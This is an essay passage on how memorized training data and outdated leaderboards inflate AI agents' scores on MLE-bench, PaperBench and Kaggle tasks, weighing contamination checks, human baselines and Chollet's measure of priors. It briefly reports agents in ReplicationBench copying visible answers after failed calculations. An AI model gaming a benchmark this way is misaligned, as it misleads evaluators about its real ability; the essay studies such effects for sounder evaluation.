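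Bits measure how much search recall saves, but not how much it affects the score. The best configuration may score only slightly higher than the hundredth best. But scores on Jigsaw were so close that even a tiny advantage could matter.

The saving could be large for real agents, because they spend much of their time on this kind of search. Bhushan and colleagues classified the reasoning of Qwen3-32B in the AIDE scaffold as it worked on MLE-bench competitions. Tuning within the current approach rose from about 15% of the classified behaviour early in a run to more than half by the end.

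Evaluators can also credit a language model's knowledge for results that come from a default configuration. When people use language models to choose hyperparameters, the first few trials often go well. On prediction problems with tabular data, *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) separated the model's proposals from the default configuration that started the search. The early advantage came from the default, which required no special knowledge. A fair comparison has to give the rival method the same starting point.

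A model that recalls a stored optimum can improve abruptly. In *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026), models searched for the best points of five standard mathematical test functions, and the researchers read the models' reasoning to find when they recognised a function. Around that moment, a model's regret (the gap between its result and the best possible one) tended to fall by several orders of magnitude. The researchers then disguised the functions by transforming their inputs and outputs, which moved the optimum. Models sometimes still recognised a function, but their regret fell more slowly because they had to search.

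That disguise makes the memorized answer useless but keeps general knowledge about the function useful. Roughly the same could be done for a Kaggle task by changing the size or composition of the dataset enough that the winner's settings are no longer the best. An evaluator can also test a suspicious setting by replacing it with a common default and rerunning the agent's program. If the program no longer earns a medal, the agent needed either the memorized setting or a search that it didn't do.

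Recalling the settings often gains nothing in a replication task. PaperBench supplies most of them in the paper and the addendum, so $p$ is already 1 and $I$ is 0 for those. Recall could help only with settings that neither document gives.

Printed results invite copying more than printed settings do. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which asks agents to reproduce astrophysics papers, hides the key numbers in each paper. When its developers left the numbers visible, some agents scored at least 15 to 20% higher by copying them, often after several failed attempts at the calculation. The models produced hidden answers from memory in fewer than 9% of cases, so in this benchmark copying from the paper was a greater risk than recall from training data.

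### All four criteria applied to Jigsaw

| Knowledge used on Jigsaw | Specific to this task? | Reachable from the materials? | Helps on similar tasks? | What does a check by the agent add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | No | Yes | Yes | It is itself a way of checking |
| Common default learning rate | No | Yes | Usually | Evidence that it suits this dataset |
| Pseudo-labelling | No | Yes, for someone who knows the technique | Yes, if unlabelled test data is available | Evidence that it helps here |
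| News that networks need little feature engineering | Partly | Only by trying both approaches | Often, with text | Replaces the tip with evidence |
| Winner's exact settings | Yes, if unusual | Only by a long search | Rarely | Little; one run confirms them |
| Winning code | Yes | Not in that form | In parts | Little; it already works |
| Test labels | Yes | No | No | Nothing |

Cross-validation and the default learning rate are know-how by any of these criteria, and the test labels are a stored answer. Pseudo-labelling is also know-how if a competent engineer would know it, which depends on how widely the technique had spread. The tip about feature engineering is harder to classify because it probably helps with other text problems, but an entrant in 2018 had to spend time finding out whether it was true.

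When the criteria conflict, reachability and transfer should get the most weight, because they are evidence of what the agent could do with a problem that nobody has written up. Specificity is mainly a quick substitute for measuring transfer. Checking is good evidence that the agent was careful, but only weak evidence of where its idea came from.

### What MLE-bench's 2024 tests found

Three of Chan and colleagues' tests, all with models from 2024, are relevant to the distinction between recall and skill. In one, GPT-4o's score on a competition did not correlate with its familiarity with the competition's pages, most of which were posts by winners. With only 75 competitions, however, the test could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.2.

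In the disguise test, GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions (standard error 0.6) and 8.4% with the rewritten ones (standard error 1.0, from ten runs). The rates are nearly equal, but the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 2.3 percentage points, so the test couldn't rule out that recognition accounted for a quarter of the medals.

The third test, the Dolos comparison with public notebooks, turned up no plagiarism among the medal-winning submissions.

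All three tests could miss an agent that reuses a winner's strategy. Suppose GPT-4o recalls the idea of retraining a model on its own predictions, and writes a new program to do it. The program shares little code with any notebook, so Dolos finds nothing. The disguised description still comes with the original data, which may be enough to prompt the idea. The familiarity test may miss it too, because a model can learn the idea from many pages and use it equally in competitions whose own pages are barely familiar to it. In slides for a 2025 talk, Chan and colleagues wrote that they hadn't been able to show any effects of contamination, but that it was "still a worry".

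Results could differ between models, judging by a footnote in the MLE-bench paper. Chan and colleagues tried to test Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro but couldn't complete the evaluation because the service kept blocking its outputs as recitation, meaning they looked like copies of existing text. Nobody knows whether the filter had found competition solutions or boilerplate code.

Another reason the tests are weak evidence about later models is that GPT-4o failed to produce a valid submission in almost half of its attempts, so it may have remembered good strategies that it couldn't carry out. A more capable agent could use the same memory to win a medal. Later models may also have memorized more. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that weren't in their input. It also repeated a comparison between familiar tasks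 and versions with slightly changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the familiar tasks and 62.5% on the changed ones. These tasks weren't Kaggle competitions, but the 13-point gap is a reason not to assume that GPT-4o's result holds for later models.

Familiarity tests may also work less well on current reasoning models, which developers train further with reinforcement learning. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) deliberately contaminated a model and then applied this kind of training. One detector's AUC fell only slightly, from about 56% to 53%, but it was barely better than guessing (50%) to begin with. Another method, which compares the model with a reference model, still reached an AUC of 88% after a shorter period of training.

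### Repetitions with models from 2025 and 2026

*ML2B* (2025), a benchmark for writing machine-learning programs from descriptions in several languages, comes closest to repeating the disguise test. It compared short, structured descriptions with obfuscated ones on ten competitions shared with MLE-bench. The structured versions gave better results on five, and the obfuscated ones led to failures on five. *ML2B* attributes the difference to clarity. But the descriptions differed in both clarity and disguise, so the result would look much the same if the models had recognised the competitions from the structured versions.

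Researchers have repeated the search for copied solutions more often. *MLE-STAR* (2025), which presents an agent that searches the web for suitable models, paired the agent's final programs with 25 popular discussion posts from seven competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the programs sufficiently novel in all 75 pairs. But its instructions were to check whether a program "just copy and pastes" the discussion, so a program that implemented a winner's plan in new code could easily pass. A prose post also often contains no program to copy.

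*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) checks for copying much more thoroughly. It compares its agent's programs with 1,350 human solutions to 30 MLE-bench competitions, and it corrects a flaw in how Dolos is usually used. The default score divides the code that two files share by all the code in both. If an agent's whole program is copied from a notebook ten times as long, the score is only 10%, far below MLE-bench's threshold of 60%. The study instead measures how much of the smaller file also appears in the larger one, which would be 100% in this example.

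The study flagged a pair of programs if their overlap and their longest matching passage both exceeded those in 95% of comparisons between different human solutions. None of the 924,750 pairs met both conditions. A second comparison used embeddings, numerical summaries that place similar pieces of code close together. The agent's programs were about as similar to human solutions to the same task as those solutions were to each other, with fewer very close matches. These results make verbatim copying unlikely, but either ordinary engineering or a remembered strategy could produce them.

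The study also argues that if an agent had memorized a winning solution, its model should be able to write it out in a single reply. The best of several full agent sessions scored much higher than a single reply without tools, which is evidence against complete recall of working programs. It is weaker evidence against recall of ideas, because an agent that remembers a winner's plan still needs to run code, fix errors and tune the settings, and would also benefit from several attempts.

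Bhushan and colleagues come closest to examining strategies. Before comparing GPT-5's solutions with public notebooks, they had a language model summarise both, so that differences in coding style wouldn't be counted as differences in method. That makes GPT-5's high average novelty more convincing. Its less novel solutions are still ambiguous, because an agent that remembers a winner's approach and one that works it out from the data can submit the same program.

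## When does a competition-winning technique become ordinary practice?

Pseudo-labelling counts as know-how if a competent engineer would know it, but what a competent engineer knows changes from year to year. Winners publish their methods, teachers put them into courses and programmers build them into software. After a few years, beginners use the methods without having heard of the competition. XGBoost, a software library for gradient boosting, is a well-documented example.

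### XGBoost after the Higgs competition

Tianqi Chen, then a PhD student, wrote XGBoost because his existing research code was too slow. He and Tong He entered it in the Higgs Machine Learning Challenge, a Kaggle contest that ran from May to September 2014. The 1,785 teams had to separate simulated signs of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, from background events. Chen and He shared XGBoost with their rivals early on, and many adopted it, according to *Machine Learning Wins the Higgs Challenge* (2014), an announcement from ATLAS, the physics experiment behind the contest.

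Gábor Melis won the contest with a combination of neural networks, scoring 3.81 on its metric against 3.72 for Chen and He, who used XGBoost. *Higgs Boson Discovery with Boosted Trees* (Chen and He, 2015) reports that they finished in the top 2%. They received a special award because their program was accurate and simple.

Boosted trees weren't new either. Physicists had used them since the 1990s, as the organisers' website, HiggsML, points out. What Chen added was mainly speed, along with some protection against common mistakes. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, report that the library ran more than ten times faster than popular alternatives on a single machine. They also describe how it limits overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training data. Each tree sorts the training examples into groups called leaves and adds one correction $w$ to every prediction in a leaf. When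 the goal is to reduce squared error, the correction is

$$w = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i}{n + \lambda}$$

where $r_i$ is the remaining error on example $i$, $n$ is the number of examples in the leaf, and $\lambda$ is a setting that shrinks the correction. With $\lambda = 1$, a leaf containing one example whose prediction is 10 too low gets a correction of 5. A leaf containing 99 such examples gets 9.9. An experienced modeller distrusts a pattern that appears only once, and the formula gives a beginner some of the same caution.

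Of the 29 winning solutions that Chen and Guestrin counted on Kaggle's blog for 2015, all from top-three teams, 17 used XGBoost and eight trained their models with nothing else. By the summer of 2016, students were using XGBoost in a class project, and *Higgs Boson Machine Learning Challenge* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2016) describes applying it to the Higgs data in the first eight weeks of a training course. In October 2017, Synced's *Tree Boosting With XGBoost* called it "a first to try, always winning algorithm".

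That advice was soon out of date. Bönisch and Losaria (2025) analysed millions of public Kaggle notebooks for *Kaggle Chronicles*, a history of the platform that they note is not peer-reviewed. They found that XGBoost dominated competition notebooks from 2015 to 2017, then gave way to LightGBM, a similar library, and to neural networks.

### Why the origin of a technique is a poor guide

"Try XGBoost first" was an insider tip in the spring of 2014 and standard advice three years later. A rule that treated everything from competition write-ups as contamination would cover the advice at both times.

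It would also be hard to apply, because the same documents often serve competitors and learners. Rust Digger's *Guide for Kaggle Higgs Challenge*, a copy of documentation from the XGBoost project, shows how to use the library from Python. Its example is a script for the Higgs contest that scores about 3.6 on the public leaderboard, and the page also links to competitors' solutions. A model trained on this page learns both how to use a standard tool and how to get a good score in one contest.

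The previous section measured recalled knowledge by $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a competent practitioner would have made the same choice anyway. This measure changes with the date, as it should. Suppose one engineer in 100 would have chosen XGBoost in early 2014. Recalling the advice then would have supplied 6.6 bits. In 2015, if we use the 17 out of 29 winning solutions as a rough stand-in for $p$, it supplied only 0.8 bits. (Winners who publish their methods aren't typical engineers, so the second figure is probably too low.)

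### Stacking, pseudo-labelling and pretrained models

To stack models, an engineer trains several, uses cross-validation to get each one's predictions for examples it wasn't trained on, and trains another model to combine those predictions. Researchers described stacking in the early 1990s, long before Kaggle existed. Competitors took combining models much further. *Gradient boosting machines and careful pre-processing work best* (2022), a review of a contest to predict energy use, notes that competitors combined large numbers of models. Many teams outside the top five also shared their solutions, which became useful examples for beginners. In Kaggle notebooks, Bönisch and Losaria found StackingClassifier, a ready-made tool that lets competitors stack models without writing the procedure themselves.

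Pseudo-labelling was also in the research literature years before Jigsaw, so what was new in the winner's post was that the method worked on this dataset. Any engineer may now know the method, but that result is still specific to one contest.

Pretrained models mostly came to competitions from research laboratories. A pretrained model has already learned general patterns from a large collection of images or text, and an engineer trains it a little further on the new task. One example is EfficientNet, a family of image models that Google introduced in 2019. Bönisch and Losaria used a language model to extract the technologies mentioned in 4,419 solution write-ups, and EfficientNet was among the most frequent. Mentions are an imperfect measure, since competitors also write about what failed. Contests can also influence research. *Academic competitions* (2023) credits the VOC challenge, an image-recognition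 contest that ran until 2012, with contributing to later object detectors such as YOLO.

### AutoGluon and the model's memory

Some software automates the whole routine. *AutoGluon-Tabular* (Erickson et al., 2020) presents a library that needs little more than a table of data and the name of the column to predict. The library prepares the data, trains several kinds of model, including boosted trees and neural networks, and stacks them. It beat most of the human entrants in some past Kaggle competitions.

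Hardly anyone would call this contamination, even though many of the library's techniques were standard practice among competitors first. Anyone can read its code and check that it contains no settings for a particular contest. It applies the same procedure to taxi fares and hospital records, so a good result on one table is some evidence that it will do well on another. That evidence would be weaker if the developers had chosen the default settings by trying many versions on the same competitions, which is one way a score can become inflated under ConStat's definition.

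Suppose AutoGluon's developers had added a file of winning settings, indexed by competition name. People would object, because the library would be looking up answers. A language model may have memorized both the general procedure and something like that file, and nobody can tell from its weights which one it used. That uncertainty justifies being more suspicious of a model's memory than of AutoGluon, but it doesn't justify penalising stacking. An evaluator should treat an agent that writes a stacking procedure from memory the same as one that loads AutoGluon with a line of code, because both use the same knowledge.

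AutoGluon's victories have another weakness, unrelated to memory. The software was from 2020, and it competed against solutions that people had entered years earlier.

### Outdated leaderboards

MLE-bench awards medals as if the agent had taken part in the original competition, but the agent has current tools. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that progress in algorithms may have made the older competitions easier.

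The Jigsaw competition closed in early 2018. Entrants could use pretrained word vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every sentence. Later that year, Google released BERT, a pretrained language model that takes the surrounding words into account. This helps with detecting insults, since many words are offensive in one sentence and harmless in another. According to Bönisch and Losaria, Kaggle competitors began using models of this type around 2018 and used them much more from 2020. An agent that can load such a model today has an advantage that almost nobody on the 2018 leaderboard had.

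Even a small advantage would matter, because very little separates the top score from the median. An improvement of less than 0.0027 would have lifted the team in 1,074th place to a bronze medal. If newer language models improve an ordinary solution by about that much, an agent can win a medal for work that would be unremarkable now, partly because it has models that the original competitors did not.

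Forecasting has changed in a similar way. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) reviewed the top 25 solutions in six contests. Those from the two contests about Walmart's sales mainly used traditional statistical methods, while those from the four later contests mostly used boosted trees and neural networks. An agent that applies boosted trees to the Walmart data uses a method that was uncommon among the top solutions it has to beat.

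Timing doesn't favour agents in every respect, because human competitors often had weeks or months, while an agent had 24 hours. The agents had a small hardware advantage, with a 24 GB graphics processor against the 16 GB one that Kaggle provides free, though many competitors used their own machines.

An outdated leaderboard is a different problem from contamination. If a developer removed every page about Jigsaw from a model's training data, an agent running on that model could still win a medal by using a newer language model. An agent limited to the tools of 2018 could win a medal by reproducing the winner's code from memory. The experiment of withholding write-ups for half of the competitions would separate the two effects, because every attempt is scored against an old leaderboard whether or not the agent's model was trained on write-ups of that competition.

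Chan and colleagues plotted medal rates against the date each competition ended. Models won medals in competitions from 2013 to 2022 but struggled with later ones, which Chan and colleagues say are often more challenging. Entrants in the later competitions also had better tools, and the models had probably read less about those competitions. Each of these differences would lower medal rates, so comparing old competitions with new ones doesn't separate their effects.

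### Ways to correct for the calendar

Chan and colleagues respond to the problem by rating how difficult each competition is for an engineer today, so one with thousands of entrants, such as Jigsaw, can count as low in complexity. They expect to update the ratings as technology improves. The ratings help readers interpret a medal rate. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 34.3% of its attempts at low-complexity competitions, compared with 8.8% at medium and 10.0% at high. But the ratings don't change the medal thresholds, and a solution that takes an engineer two hours today might earn gold on one old leaderboard and no medal on another.

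An evaluator could deal with the problem more directly by paying engineers to attempt the old competitions with current tools, but matching the original effort would be expensive. The 75 competitions in MLE-bench awarded $1,948,016 in prizes, about $26,000 per competition, and attracted many competitors who often worked for weeks. Hiring a few engineers for 24 hours each would cost much less. Their results could show whether a medal is now easy to win, but they couldn't replace a ranking of thousands, and some of the engineers may have read the winners' posts.

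Live competitions provide a field of current competitors without that expense. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should use them as a continual source of new tasks. All but one of the researchers work at Kaggle, and the other did the work there, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their main concern is leakage, and they recommend treating a test as leaked once its data has appeared online or been sent to a model. But live competitions also solve the calendar problem, because agents and people compete in the same months with access to the same software. CoMind's eight live entries show that this is practical.

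This would make results harder to compare over time. A bronze medal in 2026 and one in 2028 would come from different tasks and against different competitors, so a rising medal rate might be hard to interpret. Sculley and colleagues accept a similar tradeoff and would give up some reproducibility to get results they can trust. Some "human" results also include a good deal of automation, since Bönisch and Losaria found that competition notebooks increasingly use OpenAI's software package and AutoGluon.

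Evaluators could also run a current automated tool on the same data and report how much better the agent does. Suppose an agent beats 80% of the entrants in the taxi-fare competition and AutoGluon, given the same 24 hours, beats 74%. (Both figures are invented.) Anyone who can install AutoGluon could then get most of the agent's apparent advantage over the entrants. The agent's 6-point lead over AutoGluon better measures what the agent adds, although a few points near the top of a leaderboard can be harder to gain than many in the middle. Evaluators would have to name the version of the tool and repeat the comparison when a better one appears.

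This is probably the best remedy for routine use, since it needs no new contestants and works on the competitions already in MLE-bench. It works best for tables and other standard data. For unusual tasks, such as finding ink in ancient scrolls, there may be no ready-made tool, so engineers would have to build a baseline by hand. An agent could also beat the tool by remembering the winner's code, so evaluators would still have to test for contamination separately.

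## Is a human researcher's prior reading the right standard of fairness?

Anyone can inspect AutoGluon's code to see what knowledge went into it. When an evaluator compares an agent with people instead, the comparison also depends on what those people had read. Machine-learning researchers read papers, take courses and study past winners' posts, and nobody calls their results contaminated. A developer whose model was trained on the same material could reasonably ask for the same treatment.

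### The argument for equal treatment

Prior reading is a large part of how competitors become good. Chan and colleagues found only nine people with medals in more than 75 Kaggle competitions, and they compare a perfect score on MLE-bench with what the very best competitors achieve after years of effort. Over those years, such competitors have had plenty of time to study other people's winning solutions from earlier contests. An agent without this knowledge would be at a disadvantage against them.

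The argument runs as follows:

1. A person's prior reading doesn't make their result misleading.
2. Training on text is a model's equivalent of prior reading.
3. Evaluators should treat equivalent cases alike, so a model's training doesn't make its result misleading either.

The principle in the last step is reasonable, but the two premises are true only of some kinds of reading.

### What competitors had read by the deadline

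Winners publish their accounts after a competition closes, so none of the thousands of teams on Jigsaw's leaderboard had read the winner's post when they made their last submissions. They could have read about earlier text competitions, or about pseudo-labelling in research papers. Nobody objects to that, just as nobody objects to a student practising on last year's exam, but people consider it cheating to see the answers to the current test beforehand.

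Equal treatment counts against the agent here, because letting it know whatever its opponents could have known allows it everything published before the 2018 deadline but not the winner's post. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that rigorous comparisons of people and algorithms on the same task help support accurate claims about the algorithms. An entrant who has to find a good approach and an agent that remembers one are arguably not doing the same task, even if they receive the same files.

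Replication tasks have no such deadline. The papers in PaperBench and the original code for almost all of them are public, so a person could have read both before attempting the benchmark. Treating the agent and the person equally would then excuse the agent's prior exposure, but only because the human result might be contaminated too.

Models are also trained on far more text than people read and can memorize it more exactly, as GPT-4's base version did with the Titanic data. Someone who reads a winner's post probably remembers the main idea and perhaps a setting or two. This difference matters most for test labels and averaging weights, which are of little use unless remembered exactly.

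An evaluator can also ask people what they have seen, and a participant who already knows a paper's code can work on a different paper. People's answers may be wrong, because they forget where they met an idea, but they are usually useful. A model's account of what it has read is much weaker evidence, since its weights don't record their sources.

### Chess champions and chess programs

Even if a person and a machine had read the same things, the same score could support different conclusions about them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that because nobody is born knowing chess, a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, which would help with many other things. A chess program may owe its skill to its programmers' work, so its victories don't show that it could learn anything else. This is his reply to an old complaint about critics who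 refuse to credit machines for feats they would admire in a person: "If I beat the world's chess champion, I'd be regarded as highly bright." He also argues more generally that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data.

He proposes measuring how much of a solution a system already has when it starts. Let $\text{Sol}$ be the shortest program that does the task well enough, $H(\text{Sol})$ its length, and $H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{IS}_0)$ the length of the shortest program that can produce $\text{Sol}$ with the help of the initial system. The system's prior knowledge is

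$$P = \frac{H(\text{Sol}) - H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{IS}_0)}{H(\text{Sol})}$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a good Jigsaw solution takes 10,000 bits to write down. An agent that starts with general know-how might need another 4,000 bits, which gives $P = 0.6$. An agent that has memorized the winning program might need only 100 bits to pick it out from everything else it remembers, which gives $P = 0.99$.

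Chollet then defines intelligence, roughly, as

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

averaged over many tasks. Experience is the relevant new information that the system takes in while it learns the task. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the system can't get from what it starts with plus the best solution to its training examples. In the Jigsaw example, it can be at most 0.4 for the first agent and 0.01 for the second. Even if neither agent needed any experience, the ratio of difficulty to priors would be at most 0.67 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Both could win the same medal, but memorization leaves the second agent with almost no credit.

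Nobody can calculate these lengths for a real agent. Chollet says that fully measuring prior knowledge is generally impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with sufficiently similar priors. He designed his own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to avoid acquired knowledge. Its coloured-grid puzzles require only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, and part of the test set is private. A test of machine-learning engineering can't exclude acquired knowledge in this way, because such knowledge is much of what makes someone an engineer. Chollet's measure is therefore better suited to claims about how efficiently an agent learns than to claims about whether it can do engineering work.

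Chollet's chess example also exaggerates the contrast between people and language models. A programmer builds a chess program specifically for chess, whereas a language model learns cross-validation from the same kinds of books and discussions as people do. And a person who had memorized the winner's Jigsaw program wouldn't show much ability by typing it out. But Chollet is right that evaluators shouldn't assume a machine has the other abilities that usually go with a skill in people. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) includes a case study in which human bias affected how researchers interpreted such a comparison.

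### Three standards of fairness

"Treat the agent like a person" can mean at least three things.

One standard is that people and agents should have access to the same information during the task. PaperBench follows it by applying the same blacklist to both. The rule is fairly easy to enforce, but it doesn't account for what either already remembers.

A stricter standard requires the agent to have the same kind of prior exposure as a human competitor, though not the same amount. The agent may have read a thousand times as much, provided that a well-read competitor could have known the material when the competition started. This excludes the winner's account of the competition.

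An evaluator could also reproduce the conditions of real use instead of those the human competitors faced. An agent that predicts a company's sales can use its whole memory, including methods newer than the old Kaggle contests, but it won't have a write-up of the winning solution for that company's data.

The table shows how these standards apply to knowledge that an agent recalls from training and uses on Jigsaw. For real use, the job is assumed to be a new classification problem.

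| Prior knowledge | Same information during the task | Same kind of prior exposure | Conditions of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test labels | Allows recall; bans looking them up | Unfair; entrants didn't have them | Unfair; nobody has the labels for a new problem |
| Winning code | Allows recall; bans looking it up | Unfair; the winner hadn't released it | Unfair, unless similar code exists for the new problem |
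| Exact settings | Allows recall; bans looking them up | Unfair; entrants had to search | Unfair; the agent will have to search |
| Main idea | Allows recall; bans looking it up in a solution | Fair if earlier publications described it | Fair if the agent would also think of it for a new problem |
| Bare fact that a method worked | Allows recall; bans looking it up in a solution | Unfair; entrants had to find out | Unfair; nobody knows yet |
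| General know-how | Fair | Fair if it existed at the time | Fair, including later methods |

In PaperBench, all three standards allow the agent to use whatever the paper supplies.

Giving agents and humans equal access during the task isn't enough to support any of the claims people usually make from these scores, because an agent that had memorized the winning program would still meet that standard. A claim that an agent equals human competitors also requires that both had similar prior exposure. To forecast how useful an agent will be, the test should match the conditions of real use, which can allow more prior knowledge because the agent will have the latest methods then too.

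### What human participants knew and could look up

For PaperBench's human baseline, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning. The recruits came from universities including Berkeley, Cambridge and TU Wien, and had to pass a CV review and a technical test. Starace and colleagues collected three independent attempts at each of four papers, and assigned recruits to the papers they felt most confident about replicating.

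Participants received the same paper and addendum as the agents, with nearly identical instructions. Each had one GPU, usually the same type the agents used. They couldn't visit the sites on the blacklist but could otherwise work as they liked, including with AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. They worked part-time and logged their hours, including time when experiments ran unattended. After a week, Starace and colleagues graded the three attempts at each paper and let only the best one continue, for up to three more weeks.

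On the three papers where the best attempt reached 48 hours, people scored 41.4%. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers, in a scaffold that prevented it from finishing early. Both scores date from early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how current agents would compare with people.

o1 was ahead at first. Its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and the people overtook it after 24 hours. Starace and colleagues mention that agents had shown the same early lead in RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended research-engineering tasks that Wijk and colleagues published in 2024. Recalled code could produce an early lead, but so could the speed at which a model writes new code, especially if people spend their first hours reading the paper. Either way, who wins depends on when the evaluator stops the clock.

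People and agents followed similar rules during the attempt, but their prior exposure is harder to compare. A researcher may feel confident about a paper because she has already read it or used its code, and Starace and colleagues describe no check for this. Participants also had AI assistants. If ChatGPT had memorized part of an author's repository in training, a participant could have benefited without visiting a blocked site. The baseline therefore measures how researchers perform with the language models of the time, which is realistic but doesn't show what the researchers knew themselves.

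The method of selection also favoured people. The 41.4% comes from the best of three attempts at each paper, while o1's results are averages over three runs. If different people's scores on a paper varied with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), the best of three would beat the average by about 8.5 points, more than half of the 14.8-point gap. Starace and colleagues openly call the best of three an "expert" score, which is sensible for testing whether agents can match experts, but it does not represent the typical researcher's score. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses "anthropofabulation" for the related bias of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

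MLE-bench compares agents with thousands of people who entered real Kaggle contests, but nobody screened these entrants or recorded what they had read. Kaggle often let them submit up to five times a day and see their public score each time, whereas MLE-bench gives its agents no scores. Entrants could also use whatever their rivals shared during the contest, as many did with XGBoost in the Higgs competition, but MLE-bench bans agents from viewing solutions, even those that were public before the deadline. So agents get less information during the task than the entrants had, but their models may have been trained on material that no entrant could have seen.

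Some of these differences are unavoidable, but evaluators can report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. It also asks what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI system's. Developers with no human baseline should explain why one wouldn't be appropriate or feasible. PaperBench already reports most of these details about its human baseline. For machine-learning tasks, evaluators should also report what participants had read about the competition or paper before they began.

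### Making the comparison fairer

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does with that knowledge. In his example, babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet stare longer at an object that floats without support. They apparently know that objects fall, and poor control of their hands could explain the dropped toys.

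Firestone writes mostly about machines that recognise images, and about failures that make them look less capable than they are. The same can happen on MLE-bench when an agent has a good idea but submits an invalid file. With contamination, an agent instead performs well without the competence that an evaluator infers. Firestone's remedies still help, because they aim to remove differences in circumstances before anyone draws conclusions about ability.

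Firestone's first remedy is to give machines human limits. In one experiment he describes, researchers altered images to fool classifiers that processed them through a model of the human retina. The altered images also fooled people who saw them briefly, although people usually can't see the alterations that fool ordinary classifiers. Part of an apparent difference between human and machine minds was therefore due to a difference in eyesight. Firestone notes that programs that play video games may also receive information people couldn't have, such as a constant view of the whole map.

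For an agent that attempts Jigsaw, the equivalent would be a model trained only on text from before the contest closed. This would satisfy the prior-exposure standard, but it would require training a new model. The agent would also lack later methods that it could use in a real job, so its result would be a poor forecast of its usefulness.

Firestone also suggests giving people the limits that machines have. An evaluator could have engineers attempt an old competition in 24 hours without leaderboard scores. Some of them, chosen at random, could read the winner's post beforehand, which would make them fairer opponents for an agent whose model was trained on it. The difference between the two groups would show how much the post helps a person. This would test the argument for equal treatment, since nobody would call the readers' results uncontaminated if they did much better. With 20 engineers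 in each group and a standard deviation of 20 percentile points, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, so the experiment would detect only a large effect.

The last remedy is to adapt the task to each participant. Researchers who study how different species learn from rewards give water to rodents and money to human adults, because the same reward wouldn't motivate both equally. An evaluator could likewise give each participant a task based on a paper it hasn't seen. People could work from an older paper they had never read, while the agent worked from one published after its model's training ended. The evaluator would then have to show that the two tasks were equally hard. A new task avoids this problem because neither side can have read a solution.

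### When parity with people doesn't matter

A developer might reply that fairness to people is irrelevant because what matters is what the system can do. A company that needs accurate sales predictions doesn't care whether its agent has read more than any engineer could. If an agent can automate AI research, a safety team shouldn't discount that ability because it depends on more reading than a person could do. Chollet accepts part of this point, saying that task performance is the right measure if, and only if, doing the task as specified is the final goal.

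This is a good reply to anyone who objects only that models read more than people or remember it better. It doesn't excuse recalling the winner's solution, because nobody needs new predictions for Jigsaw's test comments. The winning solution may not even transfer to the job the contest was about. Chollet notes that winning Kaggle models are often too specialized for the benchmark to deploy on the real problem.

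Human results are still useful for interpreting a score, whatever the goal. Without them, few people could tell whether 26.6% on PaperBench is good or bad. The human score of 41.4% gives them a reference point, provided they know that it is the best of three attempts by researchers who had 48 hours and could use ChatGPT. But if a developer claims that its agent has matched those researchers, it matters whether the researchers had already read the papers' code.

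## Does knowing that a published method works give the answer away?

A researcher who has never seen the code for a PaperBench paper can still infer that the method works, since the conference would hardly have chosen the paper for a spotlight otherwise. An agent can start with the same advantage. This is indirect leakage, the help that comes from knowing that a method works without having seen anyone's implementation.

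Knowledge that a method works spreads further than the code for it. Muon, for example, is an optimizer, a rule for turning a network's errors into corrections of its weights. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) reports that Muon was invented by participants in a public contest to train a small language model in the least time, and that later papers found it helps with much larger models too. Even if a developer deleted every page about the contest from a training corpus, a model could still learn from the later papers that Muon is worth trying.

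### Ten ideas and a hidden bug

Suppose a researcher has ten ideas for improving a model, exactly one of them works, and each takes one experiment to test. If she tries them in random order, the working idea is equally likely to come up first, second or tenth, so finding it takes

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + 10}{10} = 5.5$$

experiments on average. Someone who has heard which idea works needs only one. The news contained no code and no settings, but it saved 4.5 experiments.

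Real experiments are harder to read, because a run can fail when the idea is good and the program is wrong. Suppose half of all implementations contain a bug that hides any gain, and let $q$ be the probability that the researcher gave the idea before she tested it. A run fails if the program has a bug, or if the program is correct and the idea is bad. After a failure, the probability of a bug is

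$$P(\text{bug} \mid \text{failed run}) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}}{\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)} = \frac{1}{2-q}$$

If she gave the idea a 20% chance of working before the run, she now puts the probability of a bug at 56%, only slightly above the earlier 50%, and her confidence in the idea has dropped to 11%. A complete rewrite would be free of bugs half the time, so it has about a 6% chance of showing a gain. A first attempt at a different idea with the same 20% chance would show a gain 10% of the time, so she does better to move on. Someone who knows that the idea works also knows there is a bug. A rewrite then has a 50% chance of success, so it makes sense to keep debugging.

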